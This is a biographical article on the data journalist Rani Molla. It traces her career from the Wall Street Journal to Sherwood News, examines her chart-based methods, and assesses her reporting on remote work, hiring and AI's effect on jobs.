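# Rani Molla: data reporter and correspondent on technology and work

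## Molla's career from the Wall Street Journal to Sherwood News

Rani Molla is an American business and technology data journalist, which means that collecting, analysing and charting data is a main part of her reporting. She has worked for the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg, Recode, Vox and Sherwood News, a business news outlet owned by the trading platform Robinhood. Robinhood laid her off from Sherwood in June 2026, so profiles that still list her as its senior correspondent are out of date.

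Molla comes up in debates about AI and jobs because she has written about work for several years. In the summer of 2023 she published articles on tech workers recasting themselves as AI experts and on large companies hiring a "head of AI". A copy of her Vox author page, *Rani Molla*, lists both, along with pieces on strikes, remote work and meetings after 4 pm. She is a reporter, not a labour economist, so anyone citing her should check whether a claim is her own or comes from someone she interviewed.

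Talking Biz News, a trade site on business journalism, has the best record of Molla's moves. Chris Roush reported there on her arrival at Recode, the end of her job at Vox, and her hiring and layoff at Sherwood. Her career before 2017 is much harder to date.

### Education and first jobs

Molla has degrees from Oberlin College in Ohio and Columbia Journalism School in New York. Biographies from different stages of her career agree on this, including Digital Content Next's *Rani Molla*, a 2022 page from a trade body for online publishers. The subjects and years are less certain because they come from me.sh's *Rani Molla*, an automated profile. It lists a bachelor's degree in comparative literature and Latin (2004–2008) and a master's in digital media journalism (2011–2012). The years are plausible, but the profile has a badly wrong date for her Sherwood job, so they need a better source.

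The earliest job in Molla's biographies is at the Wall Street Journal. Digital Content Next gives her title there as visual reporter, and Roush (2017), in *Recode hires data editor, politics and policy editor*, gives it as "visual journalist", which is probably the same job. Neither source gives a start or end date. If the me.sh dates for Columbia are right and she joined the paper after graduating, she started in 2012 or later.

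After the Journal, Molla became a data columnist at Bloomberg Gadfly, a commentary site from the financial information company Bloomberg. *Bloomberg Gadfly debuts on Sunday* (Roush, 2015) reported the site's launch in November 2015, and Molla left for Recode in March 2017, so she was there for about sixteen months at most. It is unclear whether she went to Gadfly directly from the Journal.

Gadfly suited a reporter who worked with charts. Talking Biz News said it published quick analysis of breaking business, finance and economics news, in pieces of 400 to 800 words, mostly with charts. A columnist at its sister site, Bloomberg View, was more enthusiastic in *New Site* (2015), a blog post written at the launch, and wrote that every column had a data source and a chart or table. The writers could use the Bloomberg Terminal, the company's data service for financial firms. Timothy O'Brien, the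 executive editor of both sites, said Gadfly focused more tightly than Bloomberg View on markets, corporate news and financial services, in an interview excerpted in *Bloomberg's O'Brien on the craft of biz news commentary* (Roush, 2017). Bloomberg later merged the two sites into Bloomberg Opinion.

Molla covered a wider range of topics than the site's focus suggests. Digital Content Next mentions her charts on internet addiction and on the energy production that keeps the internet running, though it does not separate her Bloomberg work from her Journal work.

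### Recode and Vox, 2017–2023

The firmest date in the first half of Molla's career is when she started at Recode, a technology news site that hired her as its first data editor. Roush reported on 9 March 2017 that she would start on 27 March. Dan Frommer, then Recode's editor in chief, explained the new post in a note to staff, writing that for many business stories a chart tells "a much better, more interesting, and more dramatic story" than hundreds of words.

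Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg, former Wall Street Journal technology journalists, had started Recode in January 2014. Vox Media, an online publisher with several separate sites, bought it in May 2015, so Molla worked for Vox Media from her first day at Recode. In November 2018, the company announced that Recode would give up its own website and move to Vox.com, its general news site. Axios' *Recode is moving to Vox.com* (2018) linked the move to a management restructuring and noted that Vox Media had also moved its retail site, Racked, to Vox.com earlier that year.

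The move took effect on 1 May 2019. Deighton (2019), in *Vox Media integrates Recode with flagship brand, four years after purchase*, reported that the site became "Recode by Vox" and its staff joined the larger Vox team, with reporters from each side writing for the other where necessary. Vox Media told Deighton that it planned no layoffs and intended to expand the team. In a joint note published by Talking Biz News, the editors argued that Vox's speciality, explanatory journalism (articles that give readers the background they need to follow the news), increasingly required an understanding of Silicon Valley. Roush (2023), in *Vox is retiring the Recode brand*, noted that Vox retired the Recode name in March 2023 and moved the work into its technology section.

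Molla did not change employers between Recode and Vox, though summaries of her career list them as two posts. This is why the me.sh profile can date her job at Vox.com to March 2017, two years before Recode moved there.

The order of her titles over these years is clearer than their dates. She began as data editor, according to Ragan's undated biography, *Rani Molla*. By 2022 she was senior data reporter, and by the summer of 2023 her Vox author page listed her as senior correspondent. The last change may have come when Vox dropped the Recode name, but no source connects the two.

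Molla's subject changed along with her title. The earlier biographies describe her as covering business and technology news through charts, maps and images. The 2023 author page adds a recent focus on the future of work, including the struggle over returning to the office, the Starbucks union drive, and burnout.

Vox Media laid off Molla, a senior correspondent at Vox, on 30 November 2023 (Roush, 2023). The company cut about 4% of its staff that day, mainly in design and technology roles and at Vox.com, and a spokesperson blamed turmoil in the advertising market and the growing volatility of search and social platforms (Stewart, 2023). It was the company's second round of layoffs that year.

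### Sherwood News

Ten weeks later, on 11 February 2024, Roush (2024) reported in *Molla, formerly of Vox, hired by Sherwood* that she was joining Sherwood, which was due to launch that spring. Her exact first day is not public. The website opened on 9 April 2024, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches site for new media arm* (2024).

The me.sh profile says Molla's Sherwood job began in August 2022, which cannot be right. Robinhood did not announce Sherwood until January 2023, and Axios reported that its editor-in-chief, Joshua Topolsky, began hiring that year. Molla was still publishing at Vox in the summer of 2023 and stayed on staff until the end of November. The profile also has the Vox and Sherwood jobs overlapping, which suggests that software merged two records without checking them against each other.

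Topolsky had co-founded the technology site The Verge and worked at Bloomberg Media before Robinhood recruited him. He built Sherwood around Snacks, a markets newsletter that Robinhood had acquired in 2019, and Chartr, a British newsletter and data visualisation business that it bought in December 2023. The site launched with about three dozen employees and was free to read, funded mostly by advertising. Maher (2024), in *Trading platform bets on ad-funded business journalism with Sherwood News*, compared the front page to a social media feed, with original stories among items from elsewhere.

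Molla's biography at Sherwood News describes her as a senior correspondent covering the intersection of technology and culture, and adds, "She also makes charts." She covered the big technology companies closely, often in short items. *Ahead of Musk's pay package vote*, published on the eve of a Tesla shareholder vote on Elon Musk's pay, highlighted details from a Wall Street Journal investigation into how he divides his time. In January 2026, *Meta says it's delivered new AI models internally this month* reported a Meta executive's praise for the company's unreleased models and noted that delays and accusations of rigged benchmarks had marred the previous release.

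### Robinhood's ownership and editorial independence

Robinhood runs an app that ordinary people use to trade shares, and it earns more when they trade more. They can trade shares in Tesla and Meta, the subjects of those two items. A Sherwood reporter could face a conflict of interest even on stories that never mention Robinhood, because lively coverage of a popular stock might help the owner's business. The conflict would be more direct in stories about Robinhood itself or its competitors.

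Robinhood's own plans gave some reason for the worry. The company set Sherwood up as a separate legal entity, partly to keep the journalism independent, but it also wanted the outlet to promote its brand and attract customers, according to Axios' *Robinhood launching new media arm led by Joshua Topolsky* (2023). Topolsky told Maher that Sherwood aimed to make a profit in its own right and was not meant to steer readers to the app, though he saw "a philosophical marriage" in explaining the markets to the kind of people Robinhood serves.

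Sherwood News replies more fully in its *Editorial Standards*, where it describes itself as independent of Robinhood and, in the same passage, calls its work integral to Robinhood's mission "to democratize finance for all". It promises to cover its parent when there is news, to cover competitors like any other company, and to disclose the relationship in the body of each such story. Earlier, Snacks had avoided the conflict by not covering Robinhood at all.

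Sherwood's disclosure rules handle stories about Robinhood reasonably well, but they do less to reveal the staff's financial interests. Reporters and editors must list on their biography pages any individual stock or cryptocurrency they own, except Robinhood stock, which is exempt because the whole team receives it as part of its pay. A staff reporter therefore had a financial stake in the owner's success, and a reader would have had to find the standards page to learn of it.

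Securities regulation also restricts Sherwood's coverage. Sherwood may not write about a company preparing to go public if Robinhood is helping to sell the shares, and the restriction lasts until about 25 days after trading begins. In these cases the parent company's business does limit what its journalists can publish, whatever the editors prefer. This is at least a nuisance for a technology reporter, since readers most want to know about a company when it goes public.

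None of this shows that Robinhood interfered with Molla's work, and neither Axios nor Maher reports that it interfered with anyone's. Molla had also worked under a similar arrangement at Gadfly, which was part of Bloomberg's media arm. A financial software company supports that arm, and Topolsky compared Sherwood to it.

Sherwood's weak point turned out to be its funding. Axios warned at the launch that few media companies had built businesses independent of a parent company. When Maher asked how long Sherwood had to prove itself, Topolsky said it had "plenty of runway" as long as it brought in money.

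### The June 2026 layoffs

On 16 June 2026 Robinhood announced that it would cut about 290 full-time employees, a tenth of its workforce, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the company's regulatory filing. Sherwood had already cut staff once, in January 2025. This time Molla lost her job, along with the business reporter Max Knoblauch and the technology reporter Jon Keegan, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood cuts Sherwood News staff in app content push* (2026). All three announced it on LinkedIn. On 17 June, Roush's *Molla among the Sherwood layoffs* (2026) confirmed her departure. Keegan's last day was 16 June, and Molla's was probably the same, though Roush gives only the week.

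Robinhood made the cuts at Sherwood while its business was doing well. Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told employees that the business "has never been stronger", and the company reported record trading volumes for the month. It attributed the cuts to a change in how it wanted to reach readers, through newsletters and the Robinhood app. Its statement to InvestmentNews does not mention AI, so it would be a mistake to cite Molla's layoff as an example of the AI-related job losses she has written about.

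Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sherwood would wind down its website and keep the name for newsletters and breaking news in the app, according to *Sherwood News is ending its website* (Roush, 2026). InvestmentNews had counted 28 people on the masthead before the layoffs, including contributors and business staff. It is unclear how many stayed, but LoGiurato (2026) wrote in July in *Robinhood's News Retreat* that Robinhood had "gutted the newsroom".

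Molla therefore no longer works at Sherwood as of late 2026, although a copy of her staff biography saved after the layoff still gives her old title. No later staff job is known.

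## How Molla reports with charts and data

Molla's staff biographies include jokes about how little she needs words. The Recode one lists charts, images, maps "and sometimes even text", according to Digital Content Next. Her Vox author page says she "also types a lot of words". The Recode version is closer to how her best-known chart works, with the graphic showing the finding and a short text explaining why it matters.

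### Where the numbers come from

When Molla covers a single company, she reads its filings, the financial reports that listed companies must submit to regulators. For stories about an industry, she can combine stock market values with figures from a research firm. Her reporting on jobs uses surveys and official statistics.

Molla then decides what to compare. In May 2022 she reported that older, longer-serving employees were joining the Great Resignation, the wave of quitting that followed the start of the pandemic. Young, recently hired workers in low-paid industries had led it. She had to split workers by age and length of service to find this change, because a total for the whole country could have stayed flat while it happened.

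Molla sometimes builds a whole article around one comparison. After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Vox published her article "America's gun violence epidemic, in one chart".

Molla discussed her methods on the Data Journalism Podcast on 20 March 2023. Its hosts are Alberto Cairo, who teaches data visualisation at the University of Miami, and Simon Rogers, Google's data editor. According to the episode's summary in Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of rani molla*, the topics include her favourite tools, how she uses data to tell stories, and "why data always makes journalism better". "Always" is too strong, since Molla's own experience in audio is that too many figures can confuse a listener.

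The hosts also used data without reading out any numbers. They made the episode's music by running historical quit rates from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics through TwoTone, a program that turns data into sound. The quit rate is the share of workers who leave their jobs voluntarily in a given month. Listeners can hear the rate rise and fall but cannot tell what it was in any particular year. Molla had faced roughly the same trade-off when she made a podcast about Netflix.

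### The Big Media chart

"Here's who owns everything in Big Media today" is the chart that best shows her method. Molla made it with Peter Kafka, a Recode editor who had covered media companies for years, and Recode published it on 23 January 2018. AT&T was then trying to buy Time Warner, and Disney had agreed to buy much of 21st Century Fox. The piece also circulated under a second headline, which appears in Towson University's *From Amazon, Apple, Comcast and AT&T* (2018) with the subtitle "It probably won't look like this for long."

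Molla and Kafka introduced the diagram in about 150 words, reproduced in Widescreen Review's *Here's Who Owns Everything In Big Media Today* (2018). They explained that studios had traditionally made films and shows and sold them to pay-TV distributors, who sold them to households. Netflix had disrupted this arrangement by buying from the studios, making its own shows, and selling directly to viewers. Older media companies were merging to compete. The phone companies Verizon and AT&T were entering the media business, and Google, Amazon and Apple were getting closer to it.

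Readers need that text because the diagram cannot show cause and effect. For example, it can place AT&T near Time Warner but not show why a phone company would want a film studio.

The diagram sorts companies by their main business (distributing programmes, making them, or offering video over the internet) and by market capitalisation, or market cap, which is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Some of the data came from Leichtman Research Group, a market research firm, according to *A Snapshot Of 'Big Media' … At Least For Now*, an article on the broadcasting trade site RBR+TVBR.

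The chart shows both kinds of information together, so a reader can see things that would take longer to find in a table. RBR+TVBR pointed to Comcast, which was large in both programmes and distribution, and Netflix, a big company that stood apart from the rest. Visual Capitalist, a site that publishes infographics, thought the chart helped readers see how large the two pending deals were, which it put at $52.4 billion for Disney and Fox and $85 billion for AT&T and Time Warner. Its comment is available in a repost, *Infographic Of The Day* (2018).

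### Is market value the right measure?

Market cap is a good measure for a chart about mergers because it gives a rough idea of who could afford to buy whom. Elaine He of Bloomberg Opinion also used it that June, in a "Merger Wheel" whose circles represented each company's market value. BloombergQuint's *AT&T Court Victory Revs Up Media Merger Hunt* (2018) used the wheel to argue that the technology companies' size alone was enough to explain why older media companies wanted to merge. The article also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon and Comcast had explored dividing Fox's assets between them, the kind of deal that a chart of market values helps readers understand.

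Market cap is a much worse measure of how big a company is in media. Amazon's includes its shops and cloud computing business, and Apple's comes mostly from phones. In 2020, the analyst who writes the newsletter *Media War & Peace* as eshap drew a map of the trillion-dollar technology companies beside traditional media companies, all sized by valuation. Many people called the comparison unfair for this reason. Eshap replied that the map wasn't only meant to compare the two groups by value, and that redrawing it every month showed where the industry was heading.

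I think the objection is right about any single edition of such a chart and weaker about a series.

Readers can also infer more from a chart than it shows. *Who Owns What in The Ever-changing World of Media*, a post on the blog What Kept Me Up, concluded from the Recode chart that Netflix was the biggest standalone media company in the world. That may be true of the companies on the chart, ranked by market value, but it doesn't follow that Netflix had the most viewers or the highest revenue.

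### Updating the chart as the deals closed

Recode promised to update the chart periodically and did so for at least three years. Surviving copies of the introduction show how the story changed, most clearly for AT&T. In the January 2018 edition, AT&T "wants to merge with Time Warner". In a later edition, excerpted in the Benton Institute's *Here's who owns everything in Big Media today*, AT&T owns Time Warner and is on its way to becoming a media company. Disney had also recently completed the Fox purchase by then, so this is probably the edition that What Kept Me Up dates to 3 April 2019.

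By 2021 Recode had rewritten the same paragraph to report that AT&T and Verizon, which "thought they wanted to become media companies," were getting out of their acquisitions. Amazon, meanwhile, had "jumped in with both feet" with a plan to buy MGM, the studio behind the James Bond films, for $8.5 billion including debt. Molla and Kafka also added a definition of market cap, which the first edition had used without explaining. Market cap leaves out a company's debt, so MGM's price is not directly comparable with the values in the diagram.

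The opening lines barely changed in all that time. This was efficient because the reporters could keep the explanation and update only the outdated facts. But Recode published each new edition at the article's original web address, replacing the last one. Anyone who wanted to see how the industry had changed since 2018 had to find an old copy on another site.

### What a chart of ownership leaves out

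The chart covers much less than the "everything" in its headline. Visual Capitalist noted that it leaned heavily towards video and omitted newer companies as too small, including BuzzFeed, valued at $1.7 billion, and Recode's parent, Vox Media, valued at $1 billion. Leaving out Vox Media is defensible given its size, but it meant the chart did not show who owned Recode.

Ranking outlets by audience would have produced a very different list. The Future of Media Project's *Index of US Mainstream Media Ownership* (2021), from a group at Harvard, does this and also gives each outlet's main investors, donors and owners. Wikipedia comes first, but it is a non-profit with no market cap, so it could not appear on a chart built like Recode's. The Harvard index went out of date almost at once, because its makers froze it in May 2021, apart from a few corrections, and said they would keep it current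 only if someone paid for the work.

Company names also may not show who is in charge. *The CEOs of Everything* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes Larry Ellison, the executive chairman of the software company Oracle, and his son David, who runs Paramount, as poised to become the leading media moguls of the Trump era. A diagram that sorts companies by value and line of business would put Oracle and Paramount far apart, if it included Oracle at all, and a reader would have no reason to connect them.

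The Recode chart covers less than its headline implies, but that doesn't make it a bad chart. It shows which large companies were in which part of the video business and how much investors thought each was worth.

### Numbers in audio

In 2020 Molla and Kafka covered some of the same material without charts as hosts of *Land of the Giants: The Netflix Effect*, the second season of a Vox Media podcast about large technology companies. The season began in late June. Jason Del Rey, Recode's commerce correspondent, had hosted the first season, about Amazon.

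In Discover Pods' *Hosts Peter Kafka and Rani Molla dish on Season 2 called The Netflix Effect*, Molla said that filings and other data still gave the stories "framework and context", but that the hosts had to be "much more judicious" with numbers to avoid confusing listeners or slowing the programme down. Numbers are harder to follow in audio because listeners hear one figure at a time and have to remember it until the next one, whereas someone looking at a chart can see twenty companies at once and go back to compare them.

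The team therefore used interviews to convey much of what a chart would have shown. Molla described a "trawling approach" in which they talked to everyone they could, then cut the material down to seven main topics, one for each episode. She arranged the season by theme and said it was not meant as a definitive history. The hosts kept moving sections around as they learned more. Molla found the editing longer and more complicated than for an article because many more people were involved.

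Molla most wanted listeners to consider whether Netflix differed from its competitors in its culture, business model and technology, and whether that gave it an advantage. Organizing the season by theme suited this question, because a chronological account would have scattered the evidence on each point across the season. But chronology would have made it easier to tell what came first, which matters if the claim is that an unusual culture led to the company's success.

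Kafka told Discover Pods that the hosts gave Netflix a list of executives they wanted to interview and that the company helped make them available. They interviewed Reed Hastings, then the chief executive, in Los Angeles on 5 March 2020, just before the pandemic ended in-person interviews. Such access gets a reporter first-hand answers, but it also gives the company plenty of airtime for its own version of events. The team spoke to competitors and critics as well.

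The season won a Webby, an award for work on the internet, in 2021. The Webby Awards' *Land of the Giants* lists it as a winner among limited-series and special podcasts on entertainment, and credits Molla and Kafka as co-hosts alongside five producers, editors and engineers. The award is good evidence that the team moved to audio successfully, but little evidence about Molla's data reporting, which the format kept mostly in the background.

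### The case for knowing less

Molla argued that her inexperience with Hollywood helped. She told Tink Media, a podcast marketing company, that she did not watch much television and had not known much about how Hollywood operated. A reporter with "a clean slate", she said, asks questions not already coloured by other people's understanding of the subject. She thought it also helped introduce the subject to ordinary listeners. Kafka, who had covered the field for years, supplied the expertise, and she liked the resulting "odd-couple dynamic".

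Molla had been charting Netflix, Disney and the rest with Kafka since January 2018, so she was not entirely new to the subject. She also prepared for the podcast by reading old news stories and books by Hastings, his co-founder Marc Randolph and Patty McCord, an early executive. This was sensible preparation, but a newcomer who learns about a company from its leaders may pick up their assumptions without noticing, so it helps to have a colleague who remembers what happened.

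Kafka had met Hastings while a junior reporter at Forbes, when Netflix was still sending DVDs by post and nobody else at the magazine wanted to talk to Hastings. He had also covered the company closely for about ten years, so he could compare its position in 2020 with its troubles in 2011. He judged that Netflix had an enormous lead and that losing its rivals' shows was not hurting it much. His judgement has held up well. In 2025 eshap calculated that Netflix was worth more than Comcast, Disney, Paramount, Fox and Warner Bros. Discovery combined.

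So Molla's claim is more convincing about asking questions than about judging the answers. A newcomer is more likely to ask why Netflix employees talk the way they do, and Molla was amused enough by the company's private vocabulary to wonder whether it showed commitment to the culture or to "the schtick". But judging whether an executive's reply is true, or whether a figure in a filing is unusual, requires knowing what to compare it with. Her partnership with Kafka better supports pairing a newcomer with an expert than sending the newcomer alone.

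Molla hosted Recode Daily, a short news podcast, with Adam Clark Estes in 2022. She typically interviewed a colleague about a story the colleague had reported, on anything from robocalls to the sale of moon dust. When the story was her own, Estes often hosted and she explained it. In December 2025 she appeared on Al Jazeera's podcast *The Take* to explain the contest between Netflix and Paramount for Warner Bros. Discovery.

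## Molla's reporting on work, automation and artificial intelligence

In November 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Molla reported for Vox on a study that found AI could heavily affect knowledge workers, whose jobs consist mainly of analysis, writing, design or decisions. The finding went against the common assumption that automation mainly threatens blue-collar workers. Her examples included chemical engineers, physicists and market research analysts, according to *The Reason Knowledge Workers Could Be Most Impacted By Automation* (Low, 2019), a condensed repost by the business blogger Jonathan Low.

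### The 2019 study and what it measured

*What jobs are affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019), a study from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found that workers with graduate or professional degrees would be almost four times as exposed to AI as workers with only a high school diploma. Workers whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree were the most exposed. Manufacturing workers also ranked high, and Mark Muro told Kolhatkar (2020) in an interview about the study that AI would heavily affect manufacturing occupations.

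Exposure here means the overlap between a job's tasks and what AI can do. Muro and his co-authors used a measure developed by Michael Webb, then an economist at Stanford. Webb took the text of AI patents and picked out verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease", that describe what an invention is for. He then looked for similar pairs in official US descriptions of each occupation's tasks. An occupation scored high if its tasks matched pairs common in AI patents.

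Unlike some earlier studies, this method doesn't depend on experts guessing which jobs a machine could do. But a patent shows only that someone thought an invention was worth protecting. The invention may not work well, and employers may never buy it, so the score can't predict displacement, the actual loss of jobs or hours to a machine.

Market research analysts, for example, collect data and look for patterns in it. Many AI patents cover the same tasks, so the occupation scores high. A market researcher told Molla that their team already outsourced most of its data collection and first-round analysis, and that its value lay in advising clients. AI could take over the outsourced tasks and leave this person's job intact. The people doing the outsourced work would be at greater risk, and some of them may also be market research analysts, covered by the same score.

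Later evidence is mixed, as this example would suggest. Fortune (2026) reported that Svenja Gudell, chief economist at the jobs site Indeed, said demand for workers was growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI. Her example was software development, where job postings rose 14% in the year to April. Indeed Hiring Lab, the company's research arm, found that software postings had risen almost 15% since Anthropic introduced its AI coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, while postings overall fell 7%. It cautioned that the timing does not prove that AI tools caused the recovery.

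*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to generative AI after the technology became common. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

These findings are compatible because senior roles made up 71% of the growth in software postings that Indeed measured between May 2025 and May 2026. Experienced developers may find more openings while new graduates find fewer. The postings also rose from a low level after years of decline, and they don't measure actual hiring. Molla's 2019 article was right to draw attention to knowledge workers, but her readers could not tell from the exposure scores which of those workers would lose out.

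### Remote work, unions and strikes

AI was a small part of Molla's writing about work at Vox. Two of the ten latest articles on her author page in the summer of 2023 were about AI.

Molla wrote about remote work and productivity in February and May 2022, while many employers were pressing staff to return to the office. Much of the evidence at the time came from surveys asking employees how much they got done at home. Those answers are useful but probably too favourable, because people who like working from home have a reason to rate it well and may not notice the problems it causes for colleagues, such as slower training for new staff.

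The optimistic view of 2022 has held up in later research for hybrid work, but not for fully remote work. In *The Evolution of Working from Home*, Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023) reviewed the evidence and associated fully remote work with about 10% lower productivity than fully in-person work, pointing to difficulties with communication, mentoring and motivation. Hybrid work, split between home and office, appeared to make no difference to productivity.

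Apart from any effect on productivity, remote work can help companies save on office space and recruit from anywhere, as Barrero and his co-authors noted. Molla covered the recruiting advantage in a 2023 article on small technology companies that used remote work to compete with bigger ones. Her biography that year referred to "the failed return to the office". That is a judgement about whether people went back, and it could be correct even if some of them got less done at home.

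She also followed the union drive led by Starbucks baristas and wrote about the strikes of summer 2023, which involved workers ranging from actors to delivery drivers. AI was one of the issues in the actors' strike. The Teamsters union reached a deal with UPS without striking, and Molla examined how the public's reliance on deliveries had given the union more bargaining power. She wrote practical guides as well, including one on how pregnant workers could use a new law to get extended leave or permission to work remotely.

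### ChatGPT and cover letters

In March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, Molla wrote about people using it to apply for jobs. Hiring was taking longer and companies were screening applicants with software, so applicants could feel that they were using one bot against another. In the condensed version by Low (2023), her main figure came from an online survey in which half of current and recent job seekers said they were using ChatGPT to write CVs or cover letters.

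The survey was probably by Resume Builder, a website that helps people write CVs. Sherwood News' *Employers and job candidates are dueling with AI in the hiring process* credits it with an early 2023 survey that had the same result. Half is probably too high for job seekers in general, since an online survey is likely to reach people who are comfortable with new software. A later Gartner survey found that 39% of candidates used AI. The two surveys may have used different questions, but AI use should have risen between them.

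Molla also reported that many hiring managers did not read cover letters and spent a couple of minutes at most on an applicant's qualifications. If that is right, ChatGPT did little damage to hiring, because those managers were not judging applicants by their letters. But Julia Pollak, chief economist at the jobs site ZipRecruiter, said in the Sherwood article that almost anyone could now produce a good enough letter, which made it harder for employers to weed out the weakest candidates.

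Galdin and Silbert (2025) provide some evidence for Pollak's view in *Making Talk Cheap*, a study of applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Before ChatGPT, employers there preferred applicants who tailored their letters to the job, and those applicants were more likely to complete the work. Both patterns weakened once AI could tailor the letters. They estimated that if letters carried no information, employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often. But a written pitch probably matters more on a freelance site than in an ordinary application, so Molla's hiring managers may still have been typical of larger employers.

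The Sherwood article, which probably dates from 2024, takes up many of the same questions, but it is not certain that Molla wrote it. It describes a Business Insider reporter whose job search bots sent the wrong cover letter and gave false information about the languages she spoke, though she still got a few calls back. The figures are less dramatic than the anecdotes, with LinkedIn reporting that applications per job seeker had risen 6% in a year, and the weaker job market could explain some of that.

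Employers were responding with timed tests and more face-to-face conversations. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, thought AI was only part of the problem, telling Sherwood that companies usually automated the rules they already used, such as preferring people who had held the same job before. A teacher trying to leave education had used AI to apply for about 50 jobs with little success. He lacked the experience employers wanted, and a better cover letter would not have changed that.

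### Tech workers become "AI experts"

Molla's June 2023 article on tech workers has the most data of her three pieces that year on AI at work. Low (2023) reposted it in *Why Worried Tech Workers Rebranding Themselves As "AI Experts"*. Technology companies had been laying people off and holding down pay but were still competing for AI specialists. "It's kind of a bonanza," said Zuhayeer Musa, co-founder of the salary site Levels.fyi.

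According to Salary.com figures cited in the article, employers sought AI-related skills in 1.1 million job postings in the year to 31 May 2023, more than twice as many as the year before. A posting can ask for AI skills without offering a job building AI, so the figure is not a count of openings for AI engineers.

CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower definition, counting only jobs that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. It found 331,445 such postings in the United States in 2025, less than a third of Salary.com's figure for an earlier year, and only about 1.6 million since 2010.

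The pay figures Molla reported also have limits. Payscale, a compensation software company, found that people with AI skills earned 27% more on average than typical tech workers. Levels.fyi put the median salary at $243,500 for AI engineers, 46% more than the $166,750 for other engineers. The two companies compared different groups, and neither figure shows how much an ordinary engineer would gain by learning about AI, because the specialists may already have had more education or worked for richer companies. The gap seemed to be growing. Comprehensive.io, which tracks pay at technology companies, found that pay for senior engineers specialising in AI had risen 4% since January, while senior engineers' pay overall stayed flat.

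Several of the people Molla interviewed already had some experience with AI or machine learning. Zac Brown, a 28-year-old engineer, had worked on AI for previous employers but hadn't put it on his CV. He told her the best way to learn was on the job, which is difficult for someone who needs those skills to get hired. Taylor, a developer in North Carolina, planned to get around this by moonlighting at a friend's start-up. The article gives good reasons to mention AI experience on a CV, but much weaker evidence that someone without that experience could change careers.

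AI skills did not guarantee a job. Meta had laid off Alexander Whedon, an engineer who specialised in AI, though he told Molla that he earned more as a freelancer.

Workers have continued to move towards AI since then. Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) found that AI roles had seen some of the fastest growth since 2023 in people arriving from other careers. Many of those people came from research, data analysis and engineering, where openings had been falling. That decline supports Molla's account of workers moving partly out of fear. The wider change is modest, though. The share of people switching jobs who also changed to a different type of work rose from 35% in 2019 to 38.5%.

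The divide she described has lasted too. More than 47% of software postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026. Slashdot's *IT Workers Are Now Struggling to Find Work* excerpts a Los Angeles Times report from that June, which said a tiny group of Silicon Valley employees was getting unprecedented pay packages for AI skills while many others struggled to find work. Some of the unemployed had gone back to studying and others had left the industry.

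### The "head of AI"

The third article, also from the summer of 2023, had the headline "The hottest new job is 'head of AI' and nobody knows what they do". Molla reported that LinkedIn's count of people in such posts had tripled in five years. LinkedIn members enter their own job titles, so the count would rise if companies renamed their heads of data science, and it may also have started from a very small base.

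AI has spread much further into job titles since then. Indeed found 822 frequently advertised titles mentioning AI in early 2026, up from 264 in 2022, according to *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* from the business news site PYMNTS. Almost two-thirds were outside traditional technology fields. PYMNTS suspected that many were familiar jobs with a useful keyword added.

The newsletter stormking cites a survey of chief executives in which 76% of organisations reported having a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year earlier. It doesn't name the survey, and so large a jump may partly reflect a change in the question or in who answered it. The title has probably become common, but the exact figure isn't very reliable. The newsletter also says that hardly anyone has fully defined the role, a complaint Molla made in 2023.

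### AI spending at Sherwood News

At Sherwood, Molla wrote about AI as an expense for large technology companies as well as a product. *Apple is the only Big Tech company whose capex declined last quarter*, from February 2026, compared their capital expenditure, or capex, the money a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings and equipment. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had all spent record amounts, largely on AI chips and data centres, while Apple's spending had fallen. Amazon expected to spend $200 billion in 2026.

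Sherwood News published at least two other comparisons of this kind, though it is unclear whether Molla wrote them. *The great capex divide*, from 2025, noted that much of the return on AI investment was still theoretical or far off. The Chinese company DeepSeek had made the question of returns more urgent by releasing a cheaper model. *Apple's capital spending is heading the opposite direction of Big Tech* reported that by spring 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend more than $700 billion that year. Apple had just reported record revenue for the March quarter without a strong AI product of its own.

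Capex is a good measure of who is building data centres, but it understates what some companies spend on AI. Apple relied more on partnerships, and fees paid to a partner generally count as operating costs, so its lower capex doesn't show how much cheaper its approach was overall. One quarter of record revenue also doesn't show that the approach will work, since most of Apple's sales don't yet depend on AI.

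### Her own views on AI

Molla has made no known public statements on AI safety, the risks of advanced AI or how governments should regulate AI. Her choice of stories is not evidence of a view, since reporters cover what is new and what their editors want.

Molla comes closest to giving an opinion in her June 2023 article on tech workers. She wrote that few people expected AI, unlike crypto, to be a passing fad, and that its spread would depend largely on whether businesses could use it profitably. She also wrote that tech workers were already losing jobs to AI, but gave no figure or source.
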